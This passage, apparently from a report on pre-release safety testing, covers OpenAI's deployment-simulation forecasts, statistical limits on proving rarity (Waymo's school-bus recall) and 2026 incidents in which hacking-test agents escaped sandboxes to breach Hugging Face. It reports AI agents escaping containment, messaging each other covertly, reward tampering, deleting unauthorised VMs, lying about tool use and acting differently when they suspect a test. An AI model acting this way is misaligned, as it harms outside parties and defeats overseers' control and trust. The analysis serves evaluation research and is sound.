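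The refund agent's supplier did something similar with 500 old complaints, but OpenAI has far more data. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, outside developers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern what the model says to users, such as hateful or sexual content, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

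The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed after the outcomes were known. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people were already using the model. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main published results use the April forecasts.

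### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure an error as a factor, dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller:

$$E = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right).$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. OpenAI puts the worst errors at roughly ten times larger than the median.

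Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
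| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but that rate tripled too. It reached 352 cases per million replies, compared with the 17 the company expected. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

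### Is the simulation better than assuming nothing changes?

A company could skip the simulation and assume that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the last model. For GPT-5.4, this assumption worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). Calculated from the published rates, the no-change forecast's median error is also about 1.5, and its largest error is about 5.

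The average score needs some explanation. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies, a forecast $p$ receives the score

$$S(p) = -\frac{K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N},$$

and lower is better. Errors on common misbehaviour change this score much more than errors on rare misbehaviour. What the simulation gained on lying about tools it lost again on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. With so few categories deciding the result, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

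Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when the change was large enough to matter, beating the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, choosing those cases favours the simulation, because it guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before a release which rates will move. A fairer reading is that the simulation can detect some large changes that a no-change forecast would miss by design, but also produces some false alarms and false reassurance.

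### Comparison with hard, hand-picked prompts

OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content use difficult prompts from real conversations, chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on nine kinds of content across three releases, 27 cases in all. In 13 cases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual tests predicted 7 (54%).

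Three of the six misses for the hard prompts concern extremist content. None of the models failed those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, although the failure rate in use moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. Excluding extremist content, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 cases, the simulation is right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method predicted 7 of the 9 directions correctly. The simulation's 92% accuracy is therefore a real result, but it comes from a small and favourable set of cases and should not be expected of every forecast.

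The hard prompts are less useful for estimating how often a failure will occur. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts about non-violent crime. Williams and colleagues converted such scores into expected rates by fitting a line to the records of three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the simulation predicted 12.0. The rate in use was 11.4. Similarly, a refund agent that passes every difficult test case may still make mistakes with customers.

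The simulation predicted the failure rate better than the hard prompts did for six of the nine kinds of content, but the statistical support for this advantage is weaker than it looks. The forecasts made before the release, in March, did not convincingly beat the hard prompts ($p = 0.13$). The April forecasts did ($p = 0.006$), but after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised $p$ to 0.047, and they say this result should no longer count as confirmation.

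### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond in simulation to real conversations that people had with it. A perfect simulation would have produced the same failure rates as real use, but the simulated rates differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest forecast errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

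That is encouraging, since a company can improve its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will ask. The team suspects the main cause was a mismatch between the software it used to generate replies and the software that serves real users, and has since fixed the mismatch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of check on GPT-5.5, with median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as dishonesty. These figures measure how well the simulation reproduces a model already in use, which is easier than predicting how the next one will behave.

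OpenAI also published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the rates measured after release. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future. If a developer changes its measuring method with every model, outsiders cannot tell whether its forecasts are improving.

Even a perfect simulation could mispredict failure rates, because they often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the product while the model was in use, such as new standing instructions, may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

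### Looking for misbehaviour nobody has named

Failure rates can be counted only for misbehaviour that someone has already defined. The search in step 3 is meant to find other kinds. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Williams and colleagues later ran the search on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This test covered one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew existed, and they call the evidence limited.

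For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. At that rate, a new kind of misbehaviour would have appeared about 20 times. The conclusion depends on the search catching every new kind that appears at least ten times, which the study did not establish.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

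Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its *alignment* (whether it behaves as its developer intends) was being tested, and for *metagaming* (any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it).

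| Measure | Ordinary tests | Simulated conversations | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.12% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Recognising a test when asked does not prove that the model behaved differently in it. Remarks in the reasoning about being tested are more relevant to that concern. They appeared hundreds of times more often in OpenAI's alignment tests than in real use, or at least 67 times more often.

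Training can make the problem worse. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stage of training meant only to make its earlier model o3 more capable. At the start of that stage, o3 reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of alignment tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that stage and the released version, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell which.

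The newest results suggest that replayed conversations are becoming less convincing too, at least for coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original tasks, though those came from several models.

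Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57%, which makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test. But this check can only remove cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning.

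Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, ran into the same difficulty. It had three days with a near-final version of Astra. References to being tested appeared in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given the model's frequent awareness of being tested and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

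Suspecting a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which it could attack systems outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that other developers' models had wrongly dismissed parts of real environments as simulated before security incidents, so a model with this belief could still attack real systems.

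### Agents need simulated tools

The main study covers chat, where a bad reply is only text. But an unreleased coding agent running on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so OpenAI has a second AI model simulate each tool's response. That model has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

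To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time with none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. In OpenAI's later work, with a newer model as judge, the figures were 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. A session that looks realistic can still make the forecast wrong. For example, if the simulated payment software in a test of the refund agent rejected refunds that the real software would pay, the forecast would be too low.

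### What outsiders can check

OpenAI designed and ran the method, wrote the definitions of misbehaviour and holds the conversation data. The same AI grader produces both the forecast and the measured outcome. If it misses half of the fabricated facts in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. The study also counts replies that break a rule, most of which harm no one. It shows that a developer can predict how often its own grader will flag a reply, which is a narrower result than predicting harm.

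Registering forecasts in advance is a partial remedy, and the team disclosed its mistakes. For example, it had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting this made its method look worse.

Williams and colleagues tested how well outsiders could apply the method with public data. They had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. The predicted rates differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

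A model's reasoning matters for detecting dishonesty, but external auditors usually cannot see it. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the grader normally reads the reasoning, hiding it raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are useful to an auditor who wants to know which failures are common and which are rare. But OpenAI's own staff also ran this experiment, on OpenAI models, and the WildChat conversations came from OpenAI's chatbot. Auditors have no such evidence for another developer's model, or for an agent with access to a shop's payment software.

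### Acting on a forecast

OpenAI says the simulations have informed its repairs and release decisions, but gives no case in which a repair reduced failures in use.

OpenAI's chat simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI accepted this increase, judging that the model still met its safety standard. For coding, the simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, and OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored use by its own staff. Part of the coding simulation started from conversations with an early version of Sol, so it was not a pure forecast.

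One case from OpenAI's internal monitoring would count as an incident by any reasonable definition. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, and stopped the work running on them, possibly destroying some of it. OpenAI released Sol, noted that such behaviour was still rare, advised users to supervise the model, and made reducing the behaviour a research focus. Astra followed two months later and had 34 serious flags in the simulation, compared with Sol's 73. The drop is consistent with a successful fix, but both numbers come from simulations, and Astra was more likely than Sol to suspect it was being tested.

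### Attackers and rare failures

The only misuse in replayed conversations is what occurred in the past, so none of it comes from an attacker who studies the new model's replies and adjusts, as the competitors in Gray Swan's contests did. OpenAI recommends the method as an addition to red-teaming, and a supplier would need both for the refund agent.

The other gap is rare failures, because OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that fails if a new ability creates dangers that no old conversation would trigger. A limit of one in 200,000 is good enough for most chatbot replies. But a refund agent that answers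 five million emails a year could fail at just under that rate and still make almost 25 serious mistakes a year, none of which the simulation could be expected to predict. The makers of driverless cars have had to face the question of how much testing it would take to rule out failures that rare.

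## Driverless cars: how many tests would show that failures are rare

A system that passes every test may still fail occasionally, because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Statisticians use a formula called the rule of three to calculate how high the failure rate could be. Researchers have applied it to driverless cars, and one manufacturer's detailed public crash record makes it possible to compare the calculation with what later happened on the road.

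### The rule of three

Suppose the supplier of the online shop's refund agent picks $n$ customer emails at random, and the agent handles all of them correctly. Let $p$ be the chance that it fails on any one email. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely, so the supplier can rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

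$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, is based on about 5,000 simulations. Even if an agent passed 5,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could then fail up to 600 times a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero.

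An agent that fails 6 times in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 5,000 tests without a failure. This matters when a supplier can choose which results to publish. If the supplier runs ten batches of 5,000 tests, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show its customers.

The same formula gives the number of tests a supplier needs. To be confident that a system fails no more than once, on average, in a given number of uses, the supplier needs three times that many tests without a failure. Ruling out one failure in 200,000, the limit of OpenAI's simulations, takes 600,000 such tests. If the refund agent answers five million emails a year and the shop wants to be confident of no more than one failure a year on average, the shop needs 15 million tests without a failure, or three years' worth of email.

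### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

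They also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure a rate precisely, and to prove an improvement.

| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than humans', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a car 20% safer than humans really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

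The mileage in the last row allows for failures and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the improvement in deaths were 5% instead of 20%, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the human death rate is known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. Waymo also covers most of this distance while serving the public, so the miles can mostly be used to check the decision to release the cars only after it has been made.

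### What engineers knew about very reliable software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier, with far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical testing cannot show that life-critical software is reliable enough. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand computers running in parallel.

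Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Part of their case concerns how little a clean record says about the future. Suppose that before the test, someone considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next $m$ tasks will also be clean as

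$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this probability is about one half. An agent that passed all 5,000 of its tests therefore has about an even chance of completing its next 5,000 tasks without a failure, and about a 0.5% chance of completing a million tasks in a day without one.

However, few people start out that ignorant about a product, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation for this reason. Nobody would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the test driving adds to people's existing confidence.

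An invented example shows how much prior confidence matters. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is three times the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, their confidence in the lower rate should rise to 98% under Bayes' rule. If they had started at 50%, it would rise to only 83%. A strong safety case made in advance can replace hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but then an auditor needs to examine that case at least as closely as the mileage.

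### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
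| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that federal law requires. It takes crash rates for human drivers from police records and mileage data for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 75%, instead of 82%.

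The comparison has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and these cities get little snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, still under peer review when Waymo described the results, that compared 25 million Waymo miles with people driving recent models and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars. Waymo ran the main analysis itself, but it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download, which is more than outsiders get for any AI agent covered so far.

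Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and considers its mileage still too low to test deaths separately. Its percentages imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is strong evidence that its cars are in fewer severe crashes in these cities. The mileage would meet Kalra and Paddock's condition only if nobody had died and the software had stayed the same throughout.

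For deaths, Waymo cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Separate figures for deaths on real roads would eventually allow a check on the simulation's prediction.

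None of this shows how much of the safety record is due to testing. Waymo says its software undergoes a formal safety review before deployment on public roads, so there are no unreviewed Waymo cars for comparison.

### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

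The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature worked acceptably until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Separately, a media report about a case in Atlanta led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and infers from this and the agency's talks with Waymo that similar cases had probably happened earlier.

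After "successful validation", Waymo installed a repair in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The notice does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so it is unclear whether they left out school buses or included them and missed the fault. Any road tests during the summer holidays would have encountered few school buses.

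The violations continued after the repair. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January, some of them after the recall. NHTSA later opened a review of whether the repair was adequate, because most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes another summer holiday, and the regulator has not announced a finding.

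One of the later violations had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. According to a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Tests of the software alone would not have caught this mistake. Waymo states that an independent third-party audit found that its remote assistance programme follows industry best practices. It gives no date there for the audit, which may have come after this case, but an audit of procedures cannot guarantee that every answer a worker gives is correct.

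Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer told Bloomberg that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). He may be right. The low crash rates are compatible with the school-bus fault, because the violations caused no collisions and so do not appear in the crash table. But the fault was present in 3,067 cars at once, unlike a single human driver's misreading of a stop sign.

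Other unusual conditions have caused trouble too. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars froze in December 2025 when a power failure in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights. The company issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It issued another in June because the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

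### What breaks the formula

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the system doesn't change afterwards. Both assumptions are usually false for AI agents.

First, the test sample may not represent the emails the agent will later handle. Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake on 2% of emails that mention a foreign currency and never on any others. The supplier tests it on 5,000 old complaints, of which five mention a foreign currency. There is a 90% chance that the agent passes every test, and the formula then gives an upper limit of 600 failures per million emails. If the shop later expands abroad and a tenth of its emails mention a foreign currency, the agent will make 2,000 mistakes per million, because the limit was correct only for the old mix of emails. Evaluation awareness can also make the sample unrepresentative, and choosing the emails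 better will not fix that.

The sample is even less relevant when attackers are involved. If one possible email in ten million tricks the agent, random tests will almost certainly miss it and ordinary customers may never send it, but an attacker who discovers it will send it repeatedly. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on how hard the email is to find, which the rule of three doesn't account for.

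After a software update, miles driven on the old version may no longer be good evidence of safety. Waymo had passed 100 million miles before the August release, but those miles could not reveal a fault that the release created. If Waymo had relied only on the roughly 14 million miles driven between mid-September and 5 November, the upper limit on its death rate under the rule of three would have been about 20 times the human rate, even with no deaths. A company that updates its software every few weeks cannot drive each version far enough to prove it safe. It has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for most of the evidence to carry over, and in August that argument would have been wrong about school buses.

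Tools make testing even harder because an agent's actions change what it sees next. With ten tools and six steps, an agent can call its tools in a million orders. If each tool can return five kinds of response, there are about 16 billion sequences of calls and responses, even without counting differences in the wording of the emails. A tester who tried one per second would need almost 500 years.

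Under the rule of three, the number of tests needed depends on the failure rate to be shown, not on the number of possible inputs, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country. A random sample from real use would therefore work equally well for an agent with a thousand tools. But before release there is no real use to sample from, and nobody knows how often each sequence will occur or which rare one will do serious damage.

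Whatever the sampling method, two systems could behave identically on every test in a finite set and differently on an untested input. Predicting behavior on untested inputs therefore requires an assumption, usually that they resemble the tested ones. That assumption is often reasonable, but in the case of the school buses, a small change in one part of the software was enough to make it false.

### Testing where failures are likely

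Testers need far fewer tests than random sampling requires if they know which cases are likely to cause failures. Suppose 1% of the shop's emails mention a foreign currency. If the agent passes 3,000 tests that use only these emails, its failure rate on them is at most 1 in 1,000, so they account for at most 1 failure per 100,000 emails overall. The supplier would need to test 300,000 randomly chosen emails to get the same assurance.

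The school-bus fault shows how much simulating the relevant situation can reduce the testing needed. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations correspond to slightly less than one per million miles, so a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had about a 40% chance of missing the fault. Blad reports that Waymo's safety chief put the fleet's encounters with school buses at thousands a week. If that means 3,000, there was about one citation per 1,800 encounters, and about 5,400 realistic simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. A tester who also knew that the trouble began when the software classified the car as blocking the bus might have needed only a few dozen.

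Targeted testing requires a list of dangerous situations, a simulation that reproduces them well, and knowledge of how common each one is in use. It gives no assurance about situations missing from the list. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulations and scenario tests to road testing, but still expected uncertainty to remain.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses tests in which the bad behaviour may never appear. A language model's replies vary, so each question has some probability of producing, for example, instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For most questions that probability is close to zero. The researchers look at the questions with the highest probabilities and study how the highest one rises as they test more questions.

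In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad reply, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the maximum keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of ten million questions will produce the bad reply 10% of the time. A tester who asked each of the 10,000 questions once would probably have seen no bad reply, and under the rule of three the test would have counted as clean.

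Testers can measure such small probabilities without asking a question a million times, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Someone with access to those numbers can calculate the probability of a particular reply. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast various undesirable behaviours at up to a thousand times the number of questions tested.

This method addresses the problem of rare failures most directly, because it extracts information from tests in which nothing failed. But it assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as real ones, and that the pattern among the worst cases continues beyond the observed range. A new trick that spreads among users could suddenly break that pattern. The method also requires testers to name the behaviour in advance. An engineer who had never imagined a car driving on to get out of a school bus's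 way could not have extrapolated the probability of that behaviour.

### Releasing gradually and watching

A developer can also limit how many people are affected by the faults that testing misses. Suppose an agent has a fault that occurs once in 5,000 tasks, and the developer first gives it only 1% of a million daily tasks. It fails about twice a day instead of 200 times, with an 86% chance of at least one failure on the first day. If the developer notices and withdraws the release, 99% of users never encounter the fault.

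If staff notice only one failure in ten, they need about 15 days, instead of one or two, to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. The early users also need to resemble the later ones. They won't if, for instance, a shop tries its agent in one country before using it everywhere.

Waymo's response to the school-bus fault shows that monitoring is useful but limited. The company detected the first known case about a week after deploying the release broadly, probably far sooner than a formal audit would have. It finished installing the repair in all its cars eight weeks after that case, but violations continued. Kalra and Paddock had proposed pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, which fits this pattern better than a single approval before release.

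Gradual release works only if the first failure is tolerable. A wrongful refund is tolerable, and arguably so is a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone, but the theft of a whole customer database is not. Developers have to look for failures that serious before release, in tests realistic enough to provoke them. In 2026, some of those tests reached real systems and caused incidents themselves.

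## Summer 2026: safety tests that became incidents

Testers measure how well an AI agent can hack by giving it a hacking task and switching off the filters that would normally stop it. The test environment is then the main protection for everyone else. In July 2026 that protection failed at OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, it emerged that agents had also attacked outsiders during tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models and tests at UK AISI.

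Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in a separate OpenAI case, as ComplexDiscovery points out. OpenAI itself ran the test that reached Hugging Face, and UK AISI also ran its own. Some press coverage conflated these events. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* traced all the incidents known at the time to Irregular.

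### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to turn the weakness into a working attack. The agent proves the attack worked by retrieving a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a shared service that stored software packages.

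From 8 July, agents exploited unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although each was supposed to be working alone. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of its machines, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In the process, they misused a customer's account at a second company and an application that someone was running on the cloud provider Modal.

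Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged separate actions that agents had taken against OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that alert, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

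### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had seen much of this behaviour before. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open. It tried to get internet access by attacking the shared package service, and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

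On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity inside the research environment. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic caused an outage in the package service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, reported the flaw to the manufacturer and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. The attack on Hugging Face relied on a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just closed.

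OpenAI had repaired the fault, but the repair did not address why agents kept looking for ways out. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also made the problem worse. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings, and that such attempts had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

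*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. In June, a tool raised an alert and people investigated it, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

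### What the outside investigators found

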